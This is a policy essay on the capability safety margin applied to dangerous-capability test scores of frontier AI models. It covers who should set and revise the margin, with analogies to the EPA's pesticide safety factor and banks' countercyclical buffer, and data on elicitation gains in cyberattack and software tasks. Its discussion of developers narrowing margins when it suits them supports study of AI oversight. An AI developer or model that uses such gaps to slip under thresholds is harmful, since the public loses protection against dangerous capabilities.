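The disclosure should also explain why the test is a fair proxy for the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a low score is reassuring only if a model must succeed at the test tasks before it can succeed at the dangerous one. If the model could do harm by another route, multiplying its score by 3 or 10 would not account for that risk.

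Regular disclosures would also create a track record. A developer that predicts a gain of no more than 3 can report the actual gain a year later, and everyone can compare its predictions with those of its competitors. Barnett and Thiergart note that forecasters of AI capabilities have no such record yet and may have few generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous. Companies' own estimates may not deserve trust, but nobody else can check them unless they are published.

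Barnett and Thiergart would publish the assumptions only where this is safe, so that a disclosure doesn't point attackers to a new method. They would also impose a much heavier consequence than SB 53 does, requiring development to stop if a developer gave no list of assumptions or reviewers found its justifications inadequate. They doubt that anyone can currently justify several of the assumptions, so this requirement could halt a lot of frontier work. A milder version would impose a wide default margin, such as k = 5, on any developer that failed to justify a narrower one.

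### Narrowing the margin when a model gets close

One objection is that a developer can change the margin when it becomes inconvenient. For example, it could exempt a 16-hour model from the duties by switching from k = 3 to k = 2 the week before release.

Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This could be reasonable, because an alert that triggers too early needs adjusting. But the company would be changing the threshold after the alert had triggered, based on its own judgement of how far the model is from the critical level.

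Larger promises have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

Defenders of the approach reply first that the public can see the changes. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, and OpenAI promises a changelog on the same schedule. However, a developer could narrow its margin, release a model within days and publish its justification three weeks later. Anthropic goes further and promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. A law could close the gap completely by letting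 developers apply a narrower margin only to models whose testing starts after the change is published. Wider margins could apply immediately.

Outside review is a second check. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It requires an outside review when a report covers a model over its threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Reviewers see nearly everything, may not have a financial interest in the company, and publish their views on its reasoning and redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the reviewers and can request a review itself. However, the reviewers can't block a release, and the company's yearly compliance review covers only procedure. An outside reviewer who found k = 2 indefensible could embarrass Anthropic by saying so publicly, but couldn't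 force it to change the margin.

Anthropic's own policy suggests that letting developers set and disclose their own margins isn't enough in the long run. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that having third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. A company could still propose its own margin under such a system, but a third party would have to accept it.

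The remaining reply is that liability could deter developers from choosing too narrow a margin. If a developer's records show past gains of 3 and it chose a margin of k = 1.5, people harmed by the model could use those records to argue that the company was negligent. They would still have to prove that the narrow margin contributed to the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company could pay. Company lawyers who fear a lawsuit may also keep the records sparse. Lawmakers could protect honest disclosures from use in court, but that would remove one of the few financial reasons a developer has to choose a wide enough margin.

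## Statutory defaults, floors and ranges that another body may adjust

A legislature can write a margin into a statute and let another body change it. LawAI argues that sharing the work this way can give Congress both the legitimacy of a statute and the expertise of an agency.

LawAI's argument is about defining frontier models, mostly by training compute, but it also fits a capability margin. The legislature would state the margin's purpose and set a starting number, and a regulator or standards body would adjust that number as people recorded more elicitation gains. The statute would have to grant the power to adjust it explicitly.

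### Who has to prove what

A default applies until another body replaces it. With a default of k = 3 and the 40-hour threshold, duties start at 13.3 hours. The statute might let the regulator replace 3 with any number it can justify, in which case 3 is only a placeholder. Or it might make the default a presumption, so that anyone who wants a narrower margin has to supply reliable data showing that it is safe.

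A statutory floor lets a regulator raise the margin if it can show why, but not lower it below the floor, whatever the evidence. With a floor of k = 2, duties start at 20 hours or earlier. The FRONTIER Act would also let its regulator move the compute threshold only upwards, but that would release models from the law, whereas raising k brings more of them in.

A statutory range sets both a minimum and a maximum. If the statute allows any k from 2 to 5, the regulator can make the duties start anywhere from 20 hours down to 8. The regulator needs only ordinary reasons for its choice within the range, but going outside the range takes a new law. The statute also has to set a default that applies until the regulator chooses a number.

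Suppose a model scores 15 hours and is so unlike earlier models that nobody knows how much its score would rise with better elicitation. It will cross the threshold if the score rises by a factor of about 2.7 or more.

| Design | Do duties apply while evidence is missing? | Who needs evidence to change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Default of k = 3, narrower only on reliable data | Yes, from 13.3 hours | The developer, or a regulator that wants to narrow the margin |
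| Floor of k = 2 | No, they start at 20 hours | The regulator, to raise k to 2.7 or more |
| Range of 2 to 5, starting at 5 | Yes, from 8 hours | The regulator, though ordinary reasons are enough |
| Range of 2 to 5, starting at 2 | No, they start at 20 hours | The regulator, though ordinary reasons are enough |

There are so few frontier models that whoever has to supply the evidence will often not have enough. Suppose the regulator may narrow the default margin only if it is 95% confident that fewer than one model in 20 will gain more capability than the new margin covers. Even if no model on record has exceeded the new margin, the regulator needs records of 59 models, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At 20 models a year, collecting them takes about three years. The calculation also assumes that future models will behave like past ones.

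A regulator that wants to raise a floor faces a similar problem. If one model in 20 gains more than a factor of 2, the chance that none of the first 20 models will do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. After a year, the regulator could easily have no evidence that the floor is too low. The starting number may therefore stay in place for years, so legislators should choose it as carefully as a permanent one.

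### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies developing powerful models to report to the federal government. It described these as models that could, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. It also told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

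The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the placeholder was the only number that ever applied under the order. California's legislators had already copied it into SB 1047, an AI safety bill they passed in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. LawAI's 2024 paper says a regulator could have changed the compute threshold, but Arnold and Bernardo's 2025 comments say updating was "notably absent" from the final bill, except for an inflation adjustment.

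The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that the 2024 paper is right. The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update two compute thresholds, for newly trained and fine-tuned models, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Arnold and Bernardo's description is accurate only for the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation but which the agency could not otherwise change.

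The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, as well as federal thresholds and outside comments. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. Its nine members would have included experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and none could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency missed its first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until it acted. Anyone who preferred the old threshold would therefore have gained from delay, despite the agency's legal duty to update it every year.

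The fixed cost threshold would also have limited the effect of any change the agency made to the compute threshold, because a newly trained model had to exceed both to be covered. If better algorithms had made it possible to train a dangerous model for $60 million, the model would have been exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. LawAI notes that an earlier version of the bill covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version replaced this test with the cost condition, which guarded against covering too many models rather than too few. A statute could weaken an adjustable capability margin in the same way. If it exempted every developer with revenue below $500 million, no value of k would cover a dangerous model from a smaller company.

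The two measures also gave their regulators different amounts of freedom. The Commerce Department could choose any set of technical conditions, while California's agency could change only the numbers in a fixed definition. An agency that controlled only k could adjust it for larger elicitation gains, but could not switch to another metric if test scores in hours stopped being a useful indicator of danger.

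### The tenfold factor for infants and children

American pesticide law has had a default safety margin for children since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which also took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. When the EPA limits residues in food, it normally starts with the highest dose that caused no harm in animal tests. It divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The Act added a third division by 10 to protect infants and children. If animals tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose is 0.1 milligrams without the third division and 0.01 with it.

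The Act calls this "an additional tenfold margin of safety". The margin allows for harm that a pesticide might do before or after birth, and for gaps in the data on children's exposure to the pesticide and its toxicity to them. The EPA may use a different margin only if it has "reliable data" showing that children will still be safe. The Act doesn't define "reliable data", as the Ninth Circuit pointed out in *Northwest Coalition v. EPA* (2008).

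The EPA has usually departed from the default. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviews EPA documents on 59 pesticides from 2011 to 2019. *Children and Pesticides* (2000) and *EPA Children's Health* (2013), both by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cover earlier decisions.

| Source | Pesticides | No extra factor | Threefold | Tenfold | Higher |
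|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 105, up to March 2000 | 53% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| GAO | 412, from 1996 to 2012 | 75% together with threefold | | 22% | 3% |
| Naidenko | 41 that were not organophosphates, long-term exposure through food | 88% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Naidenko | 12 organophosphates, since 2015 | 1 pesticide | 0 | 11 pesticides | 0 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. In its 2013 report, GAO counted the highest factor that the EPA applied to each pesticide, while the third row covers only one kind of exposure. For inhalation, Naidenko found an extra factor for 11 of 27 pesticides. She works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for tighter limits. She selected pesticides that farmers use heavily, pesticides often found on food, and organophosphates, which are insecticides that affect the nervous system. But GAO found the same tendency. Up to 2012, the EPA went below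 the tenfold factor about 25 times as often as above it.

The EPA may have followed the law even though it seldom kept the default. Its officials told GAO that they remove the factor when the data on toxicity and exposure are complete and the pesticide either shows no sign of harm before or after birth or causes it only at a well-defined dose. On that account, the default worked as Congress intended, because manufacturers filled the gaps in the data in return for a narrower margin. GAO's 2000 report partly supports this account. Pesticides with both missing data and signs of greater sensitivity in the young were the most likely to be recommended for the full factor, and in 19 of the 105 cases managers increased the factor to allow for other uncertainties.

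The organophosphates are evidence that a default can hold when scientists remain unsure. In 2015 the EPA decided to keep the tenfold factor for all of them because it was uncertain how they affect the developing brain. Two years later it reversed this for one of them, chlorpyrifos. According to Naidenko, the EPA removed the factor entirely in a single paragraph, relying on an unpublished study from a company that makes the chemical. In *League of United Latin Am. Citizens v. Regan* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA could not leave the limits for chlorpyrifos in place without finding them safe for infants and children.

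### When the default is too easy to override

A default offers little protection if a regulator can depart from it on weak evidence. Critics say the EPA has done this with the tenfold factor. *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises an article in which the scholars Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont argue that the agency has failed to protect children.

The Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision shows how much the default depends on the interpretation of "reliable data". Two environmental groups challenged the EPA's limits for seven pesticides. The EPA lacked adequate measurements of those pesticides in drinking water and had used computer models instead. The court accepted the models as reliable data, partly because nobody could sample the whole country's water. It also let the EPA act on three of the pesticides before receiving studies of their effects on the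 developing nervous system, which the agency itself had told the manufacturers to carry out. This makes a strict default less useful, because manufacturers have less reason to finish a study if they can get the narrower margin first.

The court was stricter about the size of the reductions. The EPA had chosen a factor of 3 for two of the three pesticides and no extra factor for the third, and the judges could not see why it had rejected "4x or 5x or 8x or 9x". They sent those decisions back for a better explanation. Judge Sandra Ikuta disagreed because the environmental groups had never asked the EPA to explain why it chose 3 over another number. In her view, outsiders have to spot each gap in the agency's reasoning and object to it in time, which is hard if they haven't seen the underlying tests.

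When a court sends a decision back to an agency, the agency may change only its explanation. In 2011 another federal appeals court found that the EPA had not justified using a factor below 10 in some of its assessments of the insecticide dichlorvos. According to GAO, the agency issued a new order the next year with the same threefold factor and a longer explanation. The EPA admitted that its earlier wording was "a form of short-hand that hid rather than elucidated its reasoning".

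"Reliable data" would be an even looser test for a capability margin. Toxicologists have a list of required studies, so the EPA can say when a manufacturer's file is complete, but no such list exists for elicitation. A developer might report that six earlier models all gained less than a factor of 2 and call this reliable data for k = 2. If those six are typical, the share of models that gain a factor of 2 or more could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

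The statute could instead specify what evidence is required to narrow the margin. For example, it could let the regulator narrow the margin once it is 80% confident that no more than one model in ten will gain more than the new margin covers. The regulator would need results from 16 models, none with a larger gain, compared with 59 under the stricter test above. The statute should also set a minimum elicitation effort for tests used as evidence.

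Allowing partial reductions is another way to keep a default adjustable without making it meaningless. The EPA's threefold factor is roughly the square root of its tenfold default, so it removes about half of the default on a logarithmic scale. A regulator could similarly cut a default of k = 5 to about 2.2 when it has good evidence on some sources of error but not others. The Ninth Circuit's objection would apply too, because the regulator would have to explain why the evidence justified 2.2 and not 3 or 4.

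A legislature can also make it harder to extend a law than to narrow it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest this for open-source AI systems, which a law might exempt at first. Before ending the exemption, a regulator might have to show that these systems materially increase a specific risk, that lighter restrictions would not be enough, and that the new restriction is narrowly tailored. Open-source systems would therefore stay exempt if evidence were missing, whereas the pesticide law keeps the stricter limit in that case. The choice between these defaults depends on whether legislators worry more about needless duties or missed dangers, so they should make it rather than the body that adjusts the number.

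### The countercyclical buffer

A range limits the harm from a weak override test, because the regulator can't go below the lower end. Banking regulators use one for the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up when lending is growing dangerously fast and can use to absorb losses in a downturn. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international standards for banks, introduced the buffer in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. National authorities normally set it between 0 and 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. At 2%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra £2 billion of capital.

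The standard includes a formula as a guide. Authorities measure how far total credit, as a share of the economy, has risen above its long-term trend. If this gap is 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero, and if it is 10 points or more, the suggested buffer is 2.5%. In between, the suggested rate is

2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8,

so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25%. Authorities can depart from the formula, and they can go above 2.5% at home, although other countries don't have to apply the excess to their own banks.

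National authorities have used this freedom very differently. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and had raised it to 2% by July 2023. The US Federal Reserve had never set a rate above zero by the end of 2024. It may have had good reasons, but a range that starts at zero doesn't guarantee any protection. The equivalent for a capability margin would be a range that starts at k = 1, which would let the regulator start duties at the full 40 hours.

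With a range of 2 to 5, the regulator could base k on the largest elicitation gain that testers recorded in the past year. If that gain were 6, k would stop at 5 and duties would start at 8 hours. A model that scored 7 hours and then gained a factor of 6 would reach 42 hours without its developer ever having had any duties. The upper limit protects developers from an overcautious regulator, but the legislature has to accept that some models will cross the capability threshold before any duties apply.

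The banking rules on timing would need to be reversed for AI safety margins. Banks usually get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in required capital, because raising capital takes time, while cuts take effect at once so that banks can keep lending in a crisis. If elicitation gains jump suddenly, a wider safety margin should take effect quickly. A narrower one should take effect only after others have had time to check the evidence.

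National rates are also harder to combine for AI models than for banks. A bank that lends in several countries holds a buffer based on the average of their rates, weighted by its lending in each. A developer can't average two countries' margins for a duty such as protecting a model from theft, because it either secures the model or it doesn't. If one country sets k = 2 and another sets k = 5, a developer that sells the same 10-hour model in both must meet the stricter country's security rules.

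## Whether any institution can revise a margin as fast as the evidence changes

A default, floor or range works only while its numbers roughly match the elicitation gains that testers are finding. How often the numbers need revising depends on how quickly those gains change, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

### How large elicitation gains are

An early survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023), covered ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times as much training computation, and some to more than 20 times. Anthropic's first buffer, from the same year, was a factor of 6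 in a similar unit, so a single good technique could have used up the whole buffer.

Researchers now run the same model under different test conditions and compare the scores. They often vary the token budget, which caps how much text the model can read and write during a task. They also vary the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on cyberattack tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the results as time horizons at 80% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a given reliability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger budgets, repeated submissions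 and parallel attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research, and cited an earlier coding result by Pimpale and colleagues. METR, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), examined whether the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models get better performance from those models than METR's general scaffolds do.

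| Source | Model | Task | Change in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Frontier models | Cyberattacks | 2.5M to 50M tokens | About 2 hours to 14 hours |
| AISI | One recent model | Cyberattacks | 2.5M to 50M tokens | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Average of six | Expert knowledge questions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one | 41.7% to 60.6% |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Average of six | Advanced mathematics | 1M to 10M tokens | Up 11.7 points |
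| McFadyen and colleagues | Average of six | Software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16M to 30M tokens | Up 0.3 points |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | Harder assistant tasks | Worst to best scaffold | Up 28 points |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | Harder assistant tasks | Worst to best scaffold | Up 6 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Low to high elicitation | 33% to 62.2% |
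| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 | Software | 8M to 32M tokens | Almost no change |
| METR | GPT-5 | Software | OpenAI's tool instead of METR's scaffold | No significant difference |

AISI's sevenfold gain is more than twice what a margin of k = 3 allows for. With the 40-hour threshold, a model that scored 6 hours on the small budget would reach 42 hours on the large one, and its developer would never have had any duties. Attackers could easily afford the larger budget, since the average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. However, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours.

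Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault affected, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

METR's results may appear to conflict with AISI's because METR started from a budget of 8 million tokens and AISI from 2.5 million. On software tasks, AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, while McFadyen and colleagues found little improvement beyond the large budgets that testers already use. Much of the gain on software therefore seems to come from replacing a budget that was too small with an adequate one. A regulator could account for this by requiring a larger budget in the test, without changing k.

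Cyberattacks are harder to deal with this way. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on one set of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports no plateau on two longer simulated attacks. The right margin therefore depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

### Whether the gains are growing or shrinking

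The gain from a bigger token budget seems to be growing, at least for cyberattacks. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 67 to 91 days when measured at 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million, a trend about 60% steeper. The elicitation gain is the ratio between these two time horizons. It therefore grew at about 60% of the slower trend's rate, doubling every 112 to 152 days (67 to 91 divided by 0.6), or roughly every four to five months.

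Four to five months is probably too fast to be a reliable trend. At that rate, a gain of 7 in mid-2026 would imply a gain of only about 1.1 a year earlier, but AISI and Irregular found substantial gains on older models too. The figure is better treated as a fast case than as a forecast.

Other gains are shrinking. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks where they tested this. On the mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt. Repeated submissions also tend to help newer models less on two of the benchmarks, probably because those models solve more tasks on the first try.

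Dependence on the scaffold shows no clear trend with model capability. Starace predicted in advance that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to the scaffold than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.5 was barely sensitive to it.

Elicitation gains are therefore uneven, and no single k would suit every kind of task. A margin wide enough for cyberattacks tested on a small budget would be far too wide for software tasks tested on a large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at many budgets instead of one, which would let a regulator see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

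Two problems with time horizons could also mislead whoever sets k. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A large gain on short tasks is therefore weak evidence for a margin that starts at 13 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, shows that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting such an error could look like an elicitation gain even though nobody had elicited more from the model.

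### What the growth of time horizons adds

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons METR measures, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. This is general progress from one model to the next, and it would continue even if elicitation stayed the same. It matters only for the part of a margin that covers improvement after the test.

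At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. A margin covering a year of successor models would need k = 10, so duties tied to the 40-hour threshold would start at 4 hours. Testing each new model before anyone uses it would remove most of that need. If tests were never more than three months apart, a k of about 1.8 would be enough.

METR's doubling time is fairly robust, since it changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, but it may not apply to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Estimates for cyberattacks have changed quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at a fixed budget in November 2025 and about half that in its next estimate,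 and two newer models then beat the new trend.

### How long revisions have taken

No institution has revised a numerical capability margin in law, so the best evidence comes from other thresholds, rules and standards. The times in the table run from when someone adopted a number, proposed a change or requested a standard, depending on the case, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Decider | Case | Time |
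|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic drops its 6× buffer, September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 months |
| Developer | Later versions of Anthropic's policy, October 2024 to March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026 | About 5, 2 and 9 months |
| Developer | Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 to February 2025 and September 2025 | About 9 and 8 months |
| Developer | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 to April 2025 | 16 months |
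| Regulator | EU delegated act on gas and nuclear investments, from draft to application | 12 months |
| Regulator | 16 US federal rules that GAO studied in 2009 | About 4 years on average |
| Regulator | US workplace safety standards, 1981 to 2010 | More than 7 years on average |
| Regulator | EPA limit on lead in air, 1978 to 2008 | 30 years |
| Standards bodies | First European AI standards, from the request in May 2023 to the target of late 2026 | About 3.5 years |
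| Legislature | California, from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 12 months |
| Legislature | US bank supervision threshold, 2010 to 2018 | Nearly 8 years |

California enacted SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, which shows how quickly a legislature can act when its members still want a law. But SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, so it isn't an example of a legislature updating a threshold.

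The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the Federal Reserve, suggested that $100 billion might be more sensible. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the lighter supervision that followed the change. A legislature that gets only one chance in eight years to revise a threshold has a reason to make a large change, and it may overshoot.

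The 16 rules GAO studied took from one year to nearly 14. In a later study, GAO found that workplace safety standards took from 15 months to 19 years. These figures may overstate the time needed to revise a margin, because many of those rules were new and complicated. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined much larger sets of federal rules and found that agencies generally finish them reasonably quickly. An agency can be faster still when a law lets it set the number directly. The Bank of England, for example, cut its countercyclical buffer in 2020 on the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

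The Commission sent a draft of the EU delegated act to experts on 31 December 2021 and published the final text in July 2022, and the act applied from January 2023. The AI Act's procedure is similar, so a year is a reasonable guess for a disputed change to a threshold, though an uncontroversial one could be faster.

European standards are slower. The Commission wanted the first AI standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC later set a target of late 2026 for the main ones. Revising one number should take less time than writing those standards from scratch, but national bodies would still have to comment and vote. The EU code's proposed two-year cycle would be faster than that, though slower than most developers' revisions.

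Developers revise their documents most often, but a new version doesn't necessarily have a better margin. Anthropic, for example, removed its 6× buffer instead of correcting it. The published frameworks show that companies can change their rules within months, but not that they adjust margins to match new measurements.

### How far behind a fixed number falls

Suppose that a legislature or agency sets k = 3, which is exactly right on that day, and that the factor needed then doubles every year. After L months without a revision, the number is too small by a factor of

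2^(L/12).

If the required factor instead doubles every D months, the shortfall is 2^(L/D). The last column below uses D = 4.5 months, the middle of the fast case from AISI's cyber tests.

| Months without revision | Shortfall if the factor doubles yearly | Shortfall if it doubles every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 36 | 8 | 256 |

If the factor needed doubles every year, it reaches about 8.5 after 18 months. Duties should then start at 4.7 hours, but under the old factor they still start at 13.3 hours. A developer whose model scores 10 hours therefore has no duties, although better elicitation could take that model well past 40 hours. After 36 months, duties should start at 1.7 hours.

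In the fast case, even a developer that revises its framework every nine months would still be short by a factor of 4. No institution in the table could keep up by changing k alone. The sensible response would be to raise the token budget in the test so that the measured score already includes most of the gain. A trend that fast is unlikely to last three years, so the figure of 256 is only illustrative.

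Publishing evidence also takes time. AISI saw the change in how models use large budgets from November 2025 and published its results in March 2026. Four months is quick for research, but in the fast case the required factor nearly doubles in that time, before any regulator or legislature has started work.

A slow institution can compensate by starting with a wider margin. If it expects yearly doubling and can revise k only every 18 months, it can start with k = 8.5. The margin is then wide enough for the whole period, but at first it imposes duties on developers of many models that need none. Faster revision allows a narrower margin, which benefits developers and gives them a reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

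### What changes if the growth isn't steady

Steady growth is the easiest pattern for a legislature. If everyone knew that the required factor, k, would double each year, a statute could set k at 3 and double it every 12 months, and nobody would have to revise the statute. How fast an institution can revise the margin matters when the changes are hard to predict.

Sudden jumps are the clearest case. Barnett and Thiergart cite one from 5% to 71% on a test involving security flaws. The scaffold that produced this jump, which reached 100% with several attempts, came out in June 2024, two months after the original test. None of the revisions in the table of past cases would reliably have been finished in that time.

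After a jump, every institution's margin is too small by the same amount, but a slower institution takes longer to correct it. Suppose the largest gain rises from 3 to 5 overnight. Duties should now start at 8 hours, but they still start at 13.3 until the margin is revised. If developers test 20 models a year and one in ten scores between those numbers, two models a year avoid duties that should apply to them. A developer or regulator that reacts in three months will probably miss one at most, while a legislature that takes three years will miss about six. Even a quick revision can't undo the release of a model whose weights anyone can download, so the margin has to include some allowance for jumps from the start.

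If gains shrink, an old margin becomes too wide. Developers then pay needless costs, but slow revision doesn't make anyone less safe. If gains are uneven across tasks, revising a single margin quickly doesn't help much, because any one value will be wrong for some of them. Whoever sets the margin then needs the power to set separate margins for each kind of risk and test.

Sometimes the measure itself stops working. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on training computation assume that larger training runs are the main source of new abilities. In September 2024, a month after the EU AI Act entered into force, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which does better by using more computation when it answers. Changing the Act's compute threshold wouldn't capture this new source of ability. Test scores can fail too. Two recent models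 solved almost all of AISI's longest cyber tasks even on the small budget, and once a model reaches 100%, a better scaffold can't raise its score. The decider then needs harder tasks before it can work out a new k.

### Who could keep up, and what data would settle it

If growth is steady, any of the four institutions could keep up by writing a schedule or formula in advance. A fixed number that only Congress or a European standards committee can change would probably fall well behind. A regulator could keep up with yearly doubling if its rule already contained the method and staff only had to recalculate k every few months, but not if each change took the four years that GAO found.

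When the evidence changes suddenly, institutions that can revise a margin within days or weeks have an advantage. Developers can do this, and so can a regulator with emergency powers or direct control of the margin. A code of practice can help if, like the EU's, it makes developers reconsider their margins when testing methods improve. Legislatures can still contribute by setting a wide starting margin.

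The uneven pattern, which has the most support so far, suits a regulator or a group of developers more than a legislature, because someone has to maintain separate margins for cyberattacks, biology and other risks. A standards body could write the test methods, including a minimum token budget, and let others set the margins.

The published measurements can't show how gains from elicitation will develop, because nearly all of them compare two test conditions at about the same date. A margin has to cover what testers will find later. Developers or regulators would need to test each model at release and again after 6 and 12 months, on the same tasks, using both the original setup and the best one available by then. They would also have to record the token budget, scaffold, number of attempts and staff time. If the score under the original setup changed, something other than elicitation would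 be responsible, such as a different way of marking answers.

One developer probably has too few models to detect a trend. Suppose gains typically vary by a factor of two around the average (a standard deviation of one doubling). With 20 models a year, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of √(2/20), or about 0.32 doublings, so a true yearly doubling would stand out. With four models a year, the standard error is 0.71 doublings, and random variation could easily hide the trend or produce a false one.

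Yearly averages would be a poor way to spot a sudden jump in capability, because a new technique would raise the scores of many models, old and new, within weeks of each other. To notice the jump in time, the body that sets the margin would need developers to report each unusually large gain as soon as they found it.

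## Who has the knowledge and the incentive to choose the right width

Whoever sets the width of the margin needs good data on how much capability the tests miss and an incentive to choose honestly. Developers have the data, but widening the margin costs them money, which gives them a reason to keep it narrow. Public bodies don't sell AI models, but they see less of the evidence, and their officials have their own incentives.

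In the rulemaking example, 18 of the 20 invented elicitation gains were 2.5 or less, one was 3.1 and one was 6. Suppose the duties cost $8 million per model, and a dangerous model that escapes them does $100 million of harm on average. The duties are then worth imposing on a model if the chance that it will turn out to be over the threshold is more than 8%. Two of the 20 models (10%) gained 3.1 or more, but only one (5%) gained more than 3.1, so the best width is k = 3.1.

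Suppose a developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. It compares $8 million with $25 million, and prefers to avoid the duties unless the chance is above 32%. It will choose a k of 2.5 or less, so the duties start at 16 hours or later. An official who gets the blame for every accident, but feels only a quarter of the developers' costs, compares $2 million with $100 million. That official will act on a 2% chance and choose k = 6, which starts the duties at 6.7 hours. The developer and the official can make these different choices even if they have the same data and are both honest.

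### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide the most detailed recent evidence on the gap between what a developer knows and what it publishes. They concern risk reporting, not the width of a margin, and the main dispute was about Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic said in the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold.

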